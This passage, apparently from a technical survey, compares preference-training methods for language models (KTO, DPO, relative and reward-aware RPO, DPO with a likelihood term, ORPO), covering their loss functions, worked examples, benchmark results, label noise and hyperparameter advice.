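With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, λ_U stays at 1 and λ_D is set between 10 and 15. The rule tilts slightly towards good answers, which "KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" attributes to most benchmarks rewarding good output more than they punish bad output. For preventing toxic replies, it suggests tilting the other way. Hugging Face gives a narrower range for the ratio of total weight on good answers to total weight on bad ones, from 1 to 4/3. The best ratio depends on the data: 4:3 worked best on subsets of three human-feedback datasets, but 1:1 worked best on UltraFeedback, where raising λ_D from 1 to 1.33 cut the BIG-Bench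 Hard score from 52.6 to 45.4.

Hugging Face reports that some users have run KTO successfully with only one kind of label. Ethayarajh and colleagues tried it with desirable answers alone, the same data that SFT would use. With beta at 0.01, KTO averaged 29.6 over six benchmarks, against 29.7 for SFT. A company that has logged only the replies its users liked will therefore get results close to those of SFT.

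### The 2024 experiments with unpaired data

When examples come from splitting preference pairs, each good answer still has a matching bad one, so good results on them don't prove that KTO can learn from unpaired feedback. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this with Llama-7B by randomly discarding a growing share of the desirable answers. When they discarded 90%, the ratio of desirable to undesirable answers was 1:10, and most undesirable answers had lost their counterpart. With λ_D set to 13.33, the KTO model still had a higher win rate than a DPO model trained on the full set.

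The Llama-7B result is not a good reason, however, to collect only undesirable examples. The baseline was easy to beat, since the same paper found that preference training by any method added virtually nothing to SFT in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Jindal and colleagues also found that, on LLaDA-8B-Instruct, removing desirable examples hurt performance much more than removing undesirable ones, even though they adjusted the weights to compensate.

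In the other experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one answer per prompt. They trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations, and used GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with those in the dataset.

| Model | Win rate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no preference training | 52.5% | 48.8–56.2% |
| DPO | 60.0% | 56.3–63.7% |
| KTO, all answers | 65.2% | 61.6–68.8% |
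| KTO, one answer per prompt | 63.1% | 59.5–66.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 62.1% | 59.0–65.2% |

Keeping one answer per prompt removed 72% of the training data and lowered KTO's score by about 2 points. Both KTO intervals overlap with DPO's, so the GPT-4 verdicts support little more than the claim that KTO is no worse than DPO. The gap was larger with human raters, who preferred KTO's answer to the dataset's 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1% of the time, a significant difference at the 5% level with 214 comparisons for each method. The human evaluation excluded questions that needed specialist knowledge, such as coding.

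The gap between KTO and DPO is most striking in maths. Starting from the Zephyr SFT model, a descendant of Mistral-7B that scored 39.0 on GSM8K, one pass over UltraFeedback with DPO raised the score to 40.0, while KTO raised it to 53.5, or 50.0 with one answer per prompt. The scores all fall on whole or half points, which suggests a sample of 200 questions and a standard error of about 3.5 points. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 13.5 points, but it could easily account for the smaller differences, including the 4 points lost by removing *z*₀. But on TyDiQA, a question-answering test in several languages, KTO lowered the model's score from 36.3 to 31.2, while DPO left it almost unchanged at 36.5.

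Jung and colleagues got the opposite ranking the same year. When they trained on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless pairs, KTO raised the win rate only about half as much as DPO. They used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for every method, which KTO's inventors consider low for KTO. But the inventors had used DPO's even lower default in their own comparisons, and KTO had done well. The ranking seems to depend on the data and the model. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026), DPO slightly outperforms KTO on Llama-3 8B.

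### Does KTO resist bad labels?

KTO sometimes beats DPO on the same pairs, which is surprising because splitting the pairs into single answers discards information. Ethayarajh and colleagues think the reason is noise in the data. Suppose someone marked answer B desirable by mistake, and the policy has learned from the rest of the data to avoid such answers, so B's log-ratio is 50 below the reference point. With beta at 0.1, B gets less than 3% of full weight in KTO's gradient, while a mislabeled DPO pair gets 99% if the preferred answer's log-ratio is 50 below the rejected one's.

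They also prove that when annotators disagree, the policy that minimises DPO's loss can still favour the answer that fewer of them prefer. Suppose that 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B. With beta at 0.1, minimising DPO's loss multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. An instruct model that wrote B 1,000 times as often as A would still write B about 17 times as often after training. Under KTO with equal weights, the best policy always writes A, even if the majority is only 51%. They concede that this conflicts with many theories of fairness.

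The problem with the first argument is that KTO's loss treats a mislabelled example and a hard one the same way. If an instruct model has a firm habit of recommending the fridge, KTO may ignore a correct answer that recommends something else. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that KTO can underfit complex data, and they suggest a lower beta and more passes over the data. But a lower beta works by weakening the discount on both kinds of example, so an adapter can't get the full benefit of both learning from hard examples and ignoring wrong labels. At a beta of 0.01, an example 50 below the reference point gets 94% of full weight, whether it is hard or mislabelled.

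The discount also takes effect late. Every log-ratio starts at zero, so a mislabelled example has full weight in the first step. With beta at 0.1, it still has 84% of that weight when its log-ratio is 8.5 below the reference point.

The paper's own tests give mixed support to the noise explanation. Replacing the value function with its logarithm makes KTO, like DPO, keep making large updates on examples it has wrong. This lowered GSM8K from 53.5 to 42.5 and removed most of KTO's lead over DPO, as the explanation predicts. But changing beta had the opposite effect from the one it predicts. GSM8K was 54.0 at a beta of 0.01, where KTO ignores hardly anything, and 45.0 at 0.5, where it ignores the most. Jung and colleagues, whose method uses the logarithmic form, found that it performed about as well as DPO once they moved the reference point to midway between the average rewards of good and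 bad answers. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) credits that method with preserving informative gradients across samples, which is nearly the opposite of the argument for ignoring some of them.

A cleaner test is to flip a known share of labels and measure the effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise at 5–20%. In *TUR-DPO* (2026), flipping 20% of the labels at random cut DPO's win rate on GSM8K problems from 58.7% to 47.6%. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) found much less damage from random flips. Flipping 20% lowered DPO's accuracy at ranking answers on Pythia-2.8B from 63.3% to 62.9%. But when the flips depended on answer length, flipping 10% lowered it to 51.7%, barely better than guessing. KTO's discount is unlikely to help much with such errors, because a model easily learns a pattern like length, and the mislabelled examples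 then soon stop being hard.

*SeaPO* (2025) compares DPO and KTO on imperfect data, in which the preferred and rejected answers may both be correct. DPO's results fluctuated slightly and KTO's improved modestly, which is consistent with the noise explanation but only weak evidence for it. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO for binary feedback, especially when one label is much more common than the other. For paired data, they recommend DPO if the pairs are clean and consistent, and KTO if they are not. This advice is sensible whether or not the noise explanation is right.

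### Learning rate, batch size and beta

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the learning rate matters more than any other setting. They recommend starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times DPO's usual default, because KTO's rewards tend to be much smaller. Hugging Face is more cautious. Its manual strongly recommends a rate between 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁶, and typically no higher than 10⁻⁶ when beta is 0.1. It also recommends a lower rate when beta is lower, and more passes over the data, rather than a higher rate, when the dataset is small. The two recommendations differ by a factor of five at the same beta, so anyone adapting a model should try several values in that range.

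The batch needs at least two examples so that a prompt can be mismatched with another example's answer. Hugging Face advises at least four per step, because a poor estimate of *z*₀ in each tiny batch stays poor even when many batches are combined into one large update.

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a beta of 0.01 to 0.10 for larger models that have had SFT, and 0.10 to 1.00 for smaller models that go straight to KTO. An instruct model fits both descriptions, because its developer has run SFT but the person adapting it has not. Their table of settings includes one instruct model, Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, for which they recommend 0.5 with KTO alone and 0.1 when KTO follows further SFT.

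## Which methods are called RPO, and what data does each need?

At least three methods are called RPO, so readers can't interpret a claim such as "RPO beats DPO" without knowing which paper it comes from. Relative RPO compares good and bad answers to different prompts. Reward-aware RPO trains the policy to match the size of the quality gap between two answers, so it needs scores. "Regularized" and "reasoning" preference optimization, from two other papers, combine DPO with an SFT loss on the preferred answer. A company that has only thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks could use relative RPO, but would have to collect more data for any of the others.

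### Relative RPO compares answers across prompts

DPO compares only answers to the same question. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Relative Preference Optimization* that people also learn from mistakes on similar questions. In their example, a poor answer about why plants need sunlight would also be a poor answer to a question about photosynthesis, so training on the photosynthesis question should make that answer less likely too.

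Their method takes a batch with *M* good answers and *N* bad ones and compares every good answer with every bad one. With *h* for an answer's log-ratio, as before, the score for good answer *i* against bad answer *j* and the loss for the batch are

$$s_{ij} = \omega_{ij}\,\beta\,(h_{w,i} - h_{l,j}), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\sigma(s_{ij})$$

With paired data, the diagonal of this matrix holds the comparisons that DPO makes. There is no such diagonal when the data are single labelled answers, but the method otherwise works the same way.

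The weight ω depends on how similar the two prompts are. A small sentence-embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and the distance *d* between two lists gives the weight:

$$\omega_{ij} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{-d_{ik}/\tau}}$$

The paper writes this distance as "cos", which normally means cosine similarity and would give the least related prompts the most weight. The accompanying code instead computes 1 minus the similarity, and *Diffusion-RPO* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which adapts the method to image generators, explicitly defines the distance the same way. Closer prompts therefore get more weight, and a lower τ makes the weight fall faster with distance.

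Suppose a batch contains the bread question and "Where should I keep a baguette overnight?" The good answer to the second question, C, recommends a paper bag, and the bad one, D, recommends the fridge. If the two prompts have a similarity of 0.6, their distance is 0.4. With τ at 0.5, the raw weights are 1 within a prompt and *e*^(−0.8), or 0.45, across prompts. Scaling each row to add up to 1 changes these weights to 0.69 and 0.31. Let the log-ratios be +2 for A, −1 for B, +1 for C and 0 for D, with beta at 0.1.

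| Comparison | Weight | Lead in log-ratio | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.69 | 3 | 0.207 | 0.595 |
| A over D | 0.31 | 2 | 0.062 | 0.663 |
| C over B | 0.31 | 2 | 0.062 | 0.663 |
| C over D | 0.69 | 1 | 0.069 | 0.659 |

DPO would use only "A over B" and "C over D", each at full weight. If the second question were about renewing a passport, with a similarity of zero, the cross-prompt weights would fall to 0.12. But Yin and colleagues put eight pairs on each GPU, and if all eight prompts were unrelated, the seven irrelevant comparisons in each row would together make up 49% of the weight.

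Because the weight sits inside the logistic function, it also changes the effective beta. "A over B" has an effective beta of 0.069 instead of 0.1, and in the batch of eight unrelated prompts it would have about 0.05. In the paper's tests, DPO's win rate rose from 58.6% to 72.3% as beta fell from 0.8 to 0.1, so some of relative RPO's advantage over DPO at the same nominal beta may come from its lower effective beta. Gu and colleagues moved the weight outside the logarithm because that worked better on image models, and their version leaves beta unchanged.

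### The term that no longer cancels

In DPO, the prompt-only term β log *Z*(*x*) cancels because both answers share a prompt. When relative RPO compares A with D, the difference between the two prompts' terms remains, but Yin and colleagues leave it out. They argue that similar prompts should have similar values of *Z*, and that for dissimilar prompts the small weight reduces the comparison's whole contribution, including the error. They also list treating *Z* as constant as a limitation and suggest that a neural network could estimate it.

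This is plausible but may not always hold. *Z*(*x*) is large when the reference model already tends to answer *x* well, and similar prompts can differ greatly in difficulty. For example, "What is 12 × 11?" and "What is 1,287 × 1,139?" would have similar embeddings, but many models get only the first one right.

A second problem is that judgements within a prompt do not show how answers to different prompts compare. To compare them, Relative RPO assumes that every good answer in the batch is better than every bad one.

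*Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues, 2024) checked this by pairing prompts at random, each with one answer, and asking annotators which answer served its own prompt better. In some pairs, one answer had earlier been preferred over another answer to the same prompt, while the other had been rejected in such a comparison. Annotators failed to prefer the earlier winner in 48% of these pairs. They preferred the earlier loser in 19% and called the rest of that 48% a tie.

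The figure probably overstates the problem for relative RPO. The prompts were random, whereas relative RPO gives most weight to similar ones. GPT-3.5 made most of the judgements in the study, and the researchers counted a tie whenever its verdict changed after they swapped the order. But the result also points to a risk in splitting pairs into good and bad labels for KTO.

Bansal and colleagues trained models on such cross-prompt judgements with a method they call Joint Preference Optimization (JPO). It replaces the answer's probability in the DPO loss with the joint probability of the prompt and answer. After SFT on Mistral-7B, JPO's win rate was 5.2 points above DPO's on summaries of Reddit posts and 3.3 points above on dialogue, but JPO had twice as many comparisons to learn from. With equal amounts of data, half of it cross-prompt, JPO still led by 4.2 points on summaries. Training on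 cross-prompt judgements alone gave a win rate of 71.7%, about 4 points above DPO's. These judgements seem to be useful when somebody actually makes them, though GPT-3.5 both labelled the training data and judged the results. They also suit data with only one answer per prompt, which is common in languages with few speakers.

### How relative RPO performed

Yin and colleagues compared relative RPO with DPO, KTO and Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). IPO is a variant of DPO that trains toward a fixed gap between the two log-ratios instead of an ever wider one. They trained models on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues and on Reddit summaries, then used GPT-4 to compare the models' answers with the preferred answers in the test data. The last column gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on the dialogues.

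| Method | Llama-2-7B, dialogue | Llama-2-13B, dialogue | Mistral-7B, dialogue | Mistral-7B, summaries | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 45.9 | 48.1 | 48.2 | 28.5 | 13.7 |
| IPO | 53.9 | 46.5 | 63.5 | 34.0 | 21.6 |
| DPO | 63.7 | 63.3 | 72.3 | 48.8 | 30.8 |
| KTO | 67.8 | 71.5 | 61.1 | 39.5 | 15.1 |
| Relative RPO, single labels | 61.3 | 70.3 | 75.0 | 50.4 | 31.2 |
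| Relative RPO, pairs | 68.8 | 72.7 | 78.5 | 50.0 | 38.9 |

The dialogue and summary figures come from 256 prompts each, so their standard error is about 3 points. The one-point leads over KTO on Llama 2 could easily be chance. The leads over DPO on Mistral-7B, 6 points on dialogue and 8 on AlpacaEval 2, are harder to attribute to chance. KTO's results range from 8 points above DPO on Llama-2-13B to 11 below on Mistral-7B. The paper lists a single learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, a tenth of what KTO's inventors recommend, which may have hurt KTO's results.

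It is less clear whether similarity weighting explains the gains. On Mistral-7B dialogue, weighting every comparison in the batch equally scored 68.4%, and putting 80% of the weight on the same-prompt comparison scored 69.9%, both below DPO. Yin and colleagues conclude that only related prompts make useful comparisons, but their single-label run fits this poorly. A shuffled batch of eight good and eight bad answers would seldom contain two closely related prompts, so the weights were probably nearly equal, yet the run scored 75.0%. Either loosely related prompts are enough, or differences of this size are partly noise.

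Relative RPO's score also depends on batch size. It was 71.5% with two pairs per GPU, slightly below DPO, and 78.5% with eight. Someone with little GPU memory may therefore see no benefit over DPO.

In all these runs, Yin and colleagues first fine-tuned a pretrained model on the preferred answers (SFT), so the results provide no direct evidence about applying relative RPO to an instruct model.

### Reward-aware RPO matches a target gap

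A DPO record shows which answer is better but not by how much. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, use that missing number. They work at the chipmaker NVIDIA and credit the company's 2024 report on its Nemotron-4 340B model with the first version of the method. For two answers to the same prompt, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{D}\big[\,a \,\|\, b\,\big], \qquad a = \beta\,(h_1 - h_2), \quad b = \eta\,\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big)$$

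Here *a* is the policy's implicit reward gap, which DPO also uses. The target *b* is the gap between the scores that a separate reward model *r*\* gives the two answers, multiplied by a constant η. 𝔻 measures how far apart the two gaps are. One option is half the squared difference. The other, which did better in the experiments, turns each gap into a win probability and takes the KL divergence between the two:

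$$\mathbb{D}[a\,\|\,b] = \sigma(b)\log\frac{\sigma(b)}{\sigma(a)} + \big(1-\sigma(b)\big)\log\frac{1-\sigma(b)}{1-\sigma(a)}$$

DPO is the special case in which the target gap is infinite, meaning that every preferred answer is infinitely better than its rival. Then σ(*b*) is 1, the second term vanishes, and the loss reduces to −log σ(*a*), the DPO loss.

The derivative of the KL version with respect to *a* is σ(*a*) − σ(*b*), so the push towards a wider gap is σ(*b*) − σ(*a*). The table compares DPO with the KL version at a target gap of 1, again with beta set to 0.1.

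| Implicit gap *a* | Lead in log-ratio | Push under DPO | Push with a target gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.12 | −0.15 |

Training stops widening the gap once it reaches the target and narrows it if it overshoots, whereas DPO keeps widening it. The difference is largest when the two answers are nearly tied. If the reward model puts A only 0.1 ahead, the first update has a weight of 0.025, a twentieth of DPO's, so a slight preference for "Great question!" would no longer become a habit. Both answers can still become less likely, as under DPO.

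Several other methods fit the same formula. IPO uses the squared distance with a target gap of ½ for every pair. Conservative DPO, used when trainers expect some wrong labels, sets the target gap from the share of labels they expect to be correct. If that share is 90%, the target gap is 2.2.

To compare losses, Sun and colleagues treated the scores of a reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, as the true preferences, both when building the training data and when evaluating the final models. They started from Llama-3 8B and 70B base models and ran SFT on 100,000 answers from a larger NVIDIA model. Then they sampled several answers to each of 120,000 user prompts and used the highest-scoring one as the preferred answer and a random other one as the rejected answer. The table gives win rates against the SFT model on the AlpacaEval prompts.

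| Method | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | 62.8 | 68.2 |
| Reward-aware RPO, squared distance | 62.8 | 73.7 |
| SimPO (a DPO variant without a reference model) | 72.0 | 77.0 |
| DPO | 71.6 | 82.2 |
| Reward-aware RPO, KL version | 72.8 | 80.9 |
| KL version, fresh answers during training, scored by the judge | 77.9 | 85.5 |
| KL version, fresh answers, scored by a learnt reward model | 58.5 | 52.2 |

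These were ideal conditions for a method that uses the size of the gap, because the same judge scored the training data and the results. Even so, the KL version only tied with DPO. One possible reason is that the researchers tuned η between 1 and 100. At the top of that range, a score difference of 0.1 becomes a target of 10, which is effectively infinite. KTO's poor results have at least two possible causes besides its loss. Its learning rates were again close to 5 × 10⁻⁷, and many of the randomly chosen "undesirable" answers must have been decent.

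Training on newly sampled answers helped more than the choice of loss. Sampling them during training added about 5 points to the KL version. Three rounds of this, with the reference model updated each time, took the 70B model to 93.8%, compared with 92.2% for three rounds of offline training, where new answers were sampled only between rounds. Using four answers per prompt instead of two made no clear difference.

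The last row of the table matters most to someone adapting a model with human comparisons but no scores. Sun and colleagues simulated this situation by hiding the judge's scores, training their own reward model on the pairs and using it for online training. The 70B policy hardly improved on the SFT model, and the learnt reward model's scores kept rising while the judge's fell. They did not test whether a learnt reward model's scores would work better on a fixed dataset, where the policy has less chance to exploit errors in the scores.

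In these experiments, too, a base model went through a new SFT stage before preference training. The section on recent model families covers NVIDIA's training of released Llama models.

### DPO with a likelihood term

In training software, "RPO" may well mean DPO plus an SFT loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* uses the name this way and shows the Hugging Face library's "rpo_alpha" setting, which controls the strength of the added loss.

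The "R" there stands for reasoning and comes from Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

where |*y*_w| is the number of tokens in the preferred answer. The added term breaks the tie that DPO leaves between raising A while lowering B and lowering both. Suppose A is 25 tokens long and α is 1. If A's log-ratio is +2, the new term is 0.08 lower than at the start, and if it is −5, the term is 0.2 higher. The DPO loss is 0.554 in both cases, but the total now favours the first.

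Pang and colleagues started from Llama-2-70B-Chat, an instruct model, and trained it on maths and science questions with known answers. For GSM8K, they sampled 30 worked solutions to each of about 7,500 problems and paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that did not. This gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs without a reward model or human annotators. They trained on the pairs, sampled again from the new model and repeated the process. In the table, ARC-Challenge is a set of multiple-choice science questions and MATH is a set of competition maths problems.

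| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-2-70B-Chat) | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the preferred solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on the preferred solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with a likelihood term, one round | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| DPO with a likelihood term, final round | 81.6 | 86.7 | 20.8 |

Plain DPO did worse than SFT on both maths sets, and on GSM8K the log-probability of the correct solutions fell during training. It rose when the likelihood term was added. SFT alone made the wrong solutions more likely along with the correct ones, presumably because they look so similar. The combination therefore needs the likelihood term to keep the correct solutions probable and the DPO term to separate them from the wrong ones.

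Pang and colleagues also tried one round of the combined loss on GSM8K after a separate SFT stage, and the score was 73.1%, the same as without that stage. This is direct but limited evidence for skipping the stage, because it used the same preferred solutions that the likelihood term was already training on and so gave the model little new to learn. SFT on new, better example answers might still help. The combined loss also contains an SFT loss, so using it removes only the separate SFT stage.

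Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive nearly the same loss from theory and call it Regularized Preference Optimization. They look for the policy that does best under a pessimistic reward model, one that fits the recorded judgements but otherwise gives the policy's own answers as little reward as possible. An answer that nobody has judged could be good or bad, but this model scores it as bad, so the best policy stays with answers that the data cover. The resulting objective simplifies to the DPO loss plus an SFT loss with weight ηβ. In their theorem, that weight is proportional to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of comparisons, because more data leave less uncertainty about the reward.

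The paper's example has three possible answers, *a*, *b* and *c*, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the data contain one comparison, in which *a* is preferred to *b*. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever *b* has probability zero, so a policy that writes *a* half the time and *c* the other half minimises it. Raising beta does not help, because it changes only the size of the DPO gradient. Adding the SFT loss changes the gradient's direction, and the combined loss is lowest when *a* has probability 1.

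In the same example, if *c* were the best answer, with a reward of 2, the combined loss would still move all the probability to *a*. The likelihood term is dangerous when the preferred answer isn't worth copying, whereas DPO requires only that it be better than the other one. If the only two answers to the bread question were answer B and a worse one claiming that bread never goes stale in the fridge, DPO would train the policy to rank B higher, and adding the likelihood term would also train it to write B.

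Pang and colleagues largely avoided this by checking the final answers, though a guess on a four-way multiple-choice question is right 25% of the time, and the reasoning behind it may be nonsense. They say it is unclear how well the method would work on tasks without a clear best answer. On open-ended questions, a trainer could drop pairs whose preferred answer scores below some threshold, as the LLM-jp-4 team did for plain DPO. Liu and colleagues also allow the SFT loss to use the starting model's own answers. When adapting an instruct model, that would pull the policy back towards the developer's assistant instead of towards the dataset. In their own experiments, Liu and colleagues used the preferred answers. They followed the training set-ups of two Zephyr chat models and report better scores than DPO on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2 for both.

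A fall in the preferred answer's probability is not always harmful. In *AIPO* (2024), performance improved even while the log-probabilities of both answers fell. The paper adds the same term to another variant of DPO as a precaution against instability. Pang and colleagues trained on the model's own samples and left open whether the term is necessary when the answers come from other models.

Anyone copying a setting for α should check whether the software divides by answer length. With beta at 0.1, DPO's initial push on the preferred answer's log-probability is 0.05. For a 200-token answer, Pang and colleagues' term with an α of 1 adds 0.005, a tenth as much, but stays constant as DPO's push shrinks. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* prints the formula without the division. Implemented as printed, the same α would add a push of 1, twenty times DPO's, and the run would effectively be SFT.

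### What each method needs

Scores are easy to turn into pairs, and pairs into labels, but each step discards information. Suppose a judge scores two answers to one prompt 9 and 7, and two answers to another prompt 3 and 2. The pairs record only which answer was better, not by how much. When the pairs are split into labels for KTO, the answer that scored 7 becomes undesirable and the one that scored 3 becomes desirable. Going the other way requires either a reward model to supply scores or a second answer to complete a pair.

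| Method | What to collect for each prompt | Pairs or scores? | Extra models besides the policy | What converting other data costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Two answers and a verdict on which is better | Pairs | Reference model | Scores lose the size of the gap; single labels are usable only where a prompt has both a good and a bad answer |
| KTO | One answer, marked good or bad | Neither | Reference model | Pairs lose the link between the two answers, and the better of two bad answers counts as good; scores lose everything except which side of the threshold they fall on |
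| Relative RPO | A pair, or one answer marked good or bad | Pairs help but are optional | Reference model and a small sentence-embedding model | Scores lose the size of the gap; every good answer in the batch counts as better than every bad one |
| Reward-aware RPO | Two or more answers, each with a score | Scores | Reference model, and a reward model unless the data already include scores | Pairs and labels have no gap size, so a reward model must estimate it, errors included |
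| DPO with a likelihood term | Two answers and a verdict, with a preferred answer good enough to copy | Pairs | Reference model | Scores lose the size of the gap, though they can first filter out pairs with a poor preferred answer; unscored pairs need another quality check |

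## Can preference training replace supervised fine-tuning on a base model?

KTO can come close to replacing SFT when the base model is strong. DPO usually does badly without SFT, and for most methods even a little SFT helps a lot. The claim that "At sufficient scale, KTO does not need SFT" comes from a heading in Ethayarajh and colleagues' paper. They tested it only on base models, so the claim is not about released chat models.

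### The source of the claim

Ethayarajh and colleagues ran DPO and KTO, with and without SFT first, on Pythia base models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama base models with 7, 13 and 30 billion. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers with the SFT target for each prompt, judging helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness.

Llama models with 13 and 30 billion parameters did about as well with KTO alone as with SFT followed by KTO. Every other method in the paper did worse without SFT. KTO alone also beat DPO alone on all three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters. On Pythia, the two did not differ significantly.

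The paper suggests that a model needs a minimum capacity before such differences appear. But the largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters, and KTO already had a clear lead on a Llama model with 7 billion. The quality of the pretrained model probably matters more than its size. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) argues that preference training often works by reweighting behaviour that a model can already produce. If a base model answers the bread question properly half the time, judgements can make those answers more common, but if it almost never does, there are few good answers to reinforce.

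Recent base models answer questions surprisingly well. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) gave the base Llama-3.1-8B questions from two Reddit forums. A GPT-5-nano judge compared its answers with the human answers Reddit users had favoured, and preferred the model's 55% of the time on engineering and 61% on cooking.

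In the KTO experiment, the SFT stage trained the model to imitate a subset of the preferred answers, which KTO would later train on anyway. The experiment therefore tests only whether it helps to train on those answers in a separate stage first, not whether SFT on a large set of new example answers would help.

Ethayarajh and colleagues later gave results for the Llama-3 8B base model, trained on UltraFeedback with separately tuned settings for each route.

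| Training | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then KTO | 10.59 | 65.15 | 60.20 |
| KTO only | 11.25 | 65.26 | 57.92 |

None of these differences is convincing. Both GSM8K scores are consistent with a test of 1,319 problems, which gives each a standard error of about 1.3 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 2.3 points. The two routes look equally good, but on AlpacaEval neither comes close to the 26.0 that Meng and colleagues measured for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their set-up may have differed in other ways, however.

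### What goes wrong with DPO alone

Without SFT, DPO made the models' answers much longer. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that these models rambled and made up entire conversations. Asked about storing bread, such a model might discuss the fridge, then write the user's next question and answer that too. The judge's instructions included conciseness as a criterion, so the extra text made DPO lose comparisons even when the first part of the answer was good.

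Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) had already found something similar in *Zephyr*. They trained the base model Mistral-7B on about 200,000 UltraChat dialogues written by GPT-3.5 Turbo and on UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts with answers scored by GPT-4. The AlpacaEval figures below come from the original version of the test, which compares answers with those of an older OpenAI model and does not correct for length.

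| Training of Mistral-7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on UltraFeedback, no SFT | 4.76 | 30.8 |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.7 |
| The same, then SFT on UltraFeedback's best answers | 6.19 | 78.5 |
| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 7.00 | 86.1 |

Tunstall and colleagues conclude that a model cannot learn from feedback at all without SFT, but their sample output suggests a narrower explanation, that the DPO-only model had not learnt the chat format. On a riddle about overtaking someone in a race, it gave the right answer, word for word the same as the model trained with SFT and DPO. It then failed to stop and repeatedly printed the markers that separate the speakers' turns.

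The comparison also leaves out the untrained Mistral-7B, so it doesn't show how much DPO alone improved the model. The SFT models were trained on 200,000 dialogues that the DPO-only model was not, which must account for some of their advantage. The DPO learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, may also be too low for a base model that has to learn a whole format. These problems make the size of the gap between the models uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

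The DPO loss is a likely reason for the failure to stop. The preferred and rejected answers both end with a stop marker. DPO makes stopping more likely after the preferred answer and less likely after the rejected one, with equal weight, so the model gets very little training in stopping after answers in general.

KTO starts with the same balance, but its two pushes can become unequal. Once B's log-ratio is far below A's, DPO nearly stops pushing either answer, while KTO still pushes A up but barely pushes B down. KTO is then mostly training the model to write good answers, much as SFT would. This would explain why KTO kept answers at roughly their original length, but the paper does not test this explanation, which also does not account for the tie on Pythia.

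Karouzos and colleagues made the same comparison more recently. They trained the base model OLMo-3-7B on judgements about cybercrime prompts, then tested it on prompts about cybercrime and violence. Before training, OpenAI's moderation system rated 36% of the cybercrime answers and 48% of the violence answers as safe. These figures rose to 55% and 58% after DPO alone, and to 75% and 76% after KTO alone. KTO's lead is large, but the measure is weak evidence of usefulness, since harmless rambling counts as safe.

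KTO without SFT also transferred poorly in the summarisation test. Llama-3.1-8B's win rate was 38 points lower on news articles than on the Reddit posts it had trained on. The drop was 32 points for DPO after SFT on the Reddit data, so the missing SFT stage is probably not the main cause.

### One-stage methods keep the SFT loss

Some methods claim to remove the SFT stage by putting an SFT term inside the preference loss. The best known is Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (*ORPO*; Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024). Hong and colleagues began with a weakness of SFT. When they trained a small model on only the preferred answers in the Helpful and Harmless data, the rejected answers became more likely too. Pang and colleagues saw the same weakness in maths.

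ORPO adds a penalty for this. Let *p*_w and *p*_l be the average per-token probabilities (geometric means) of the preferred and rejected answers. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p_w \;-\; \lambda\,\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_w/(1-p_w)}{p_l/(1-p_l)}\right)$$

The first term is the SFT loss, averaged over tokens. The second falls as the odds of the preferred answer rise relative to those of the rejected one. ORPO has no reference model, which saves memory.

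The weight λ is usually small. Hong and colleagues used 0.1 for Mistral-7B. Suppose *p*_w is 0.5 for answer A and *p*_l is 0.4 for answer B. The SFT term pushes log *p*_w up with a strength of 1, and the second term adds 0.08. The second term also pushes log *p*_l down with a strength of only 0.067, about a sixteenth of the total push on A. With these settings, ORPO is mostly SFT with a mild penalty. It removes a training stage, but it still needs preferred answers that are worth copying, as does DPO with a likelihood term.

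*ASFT* (2024), short for Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning, treats the two answers separately. Its loss simplifies to

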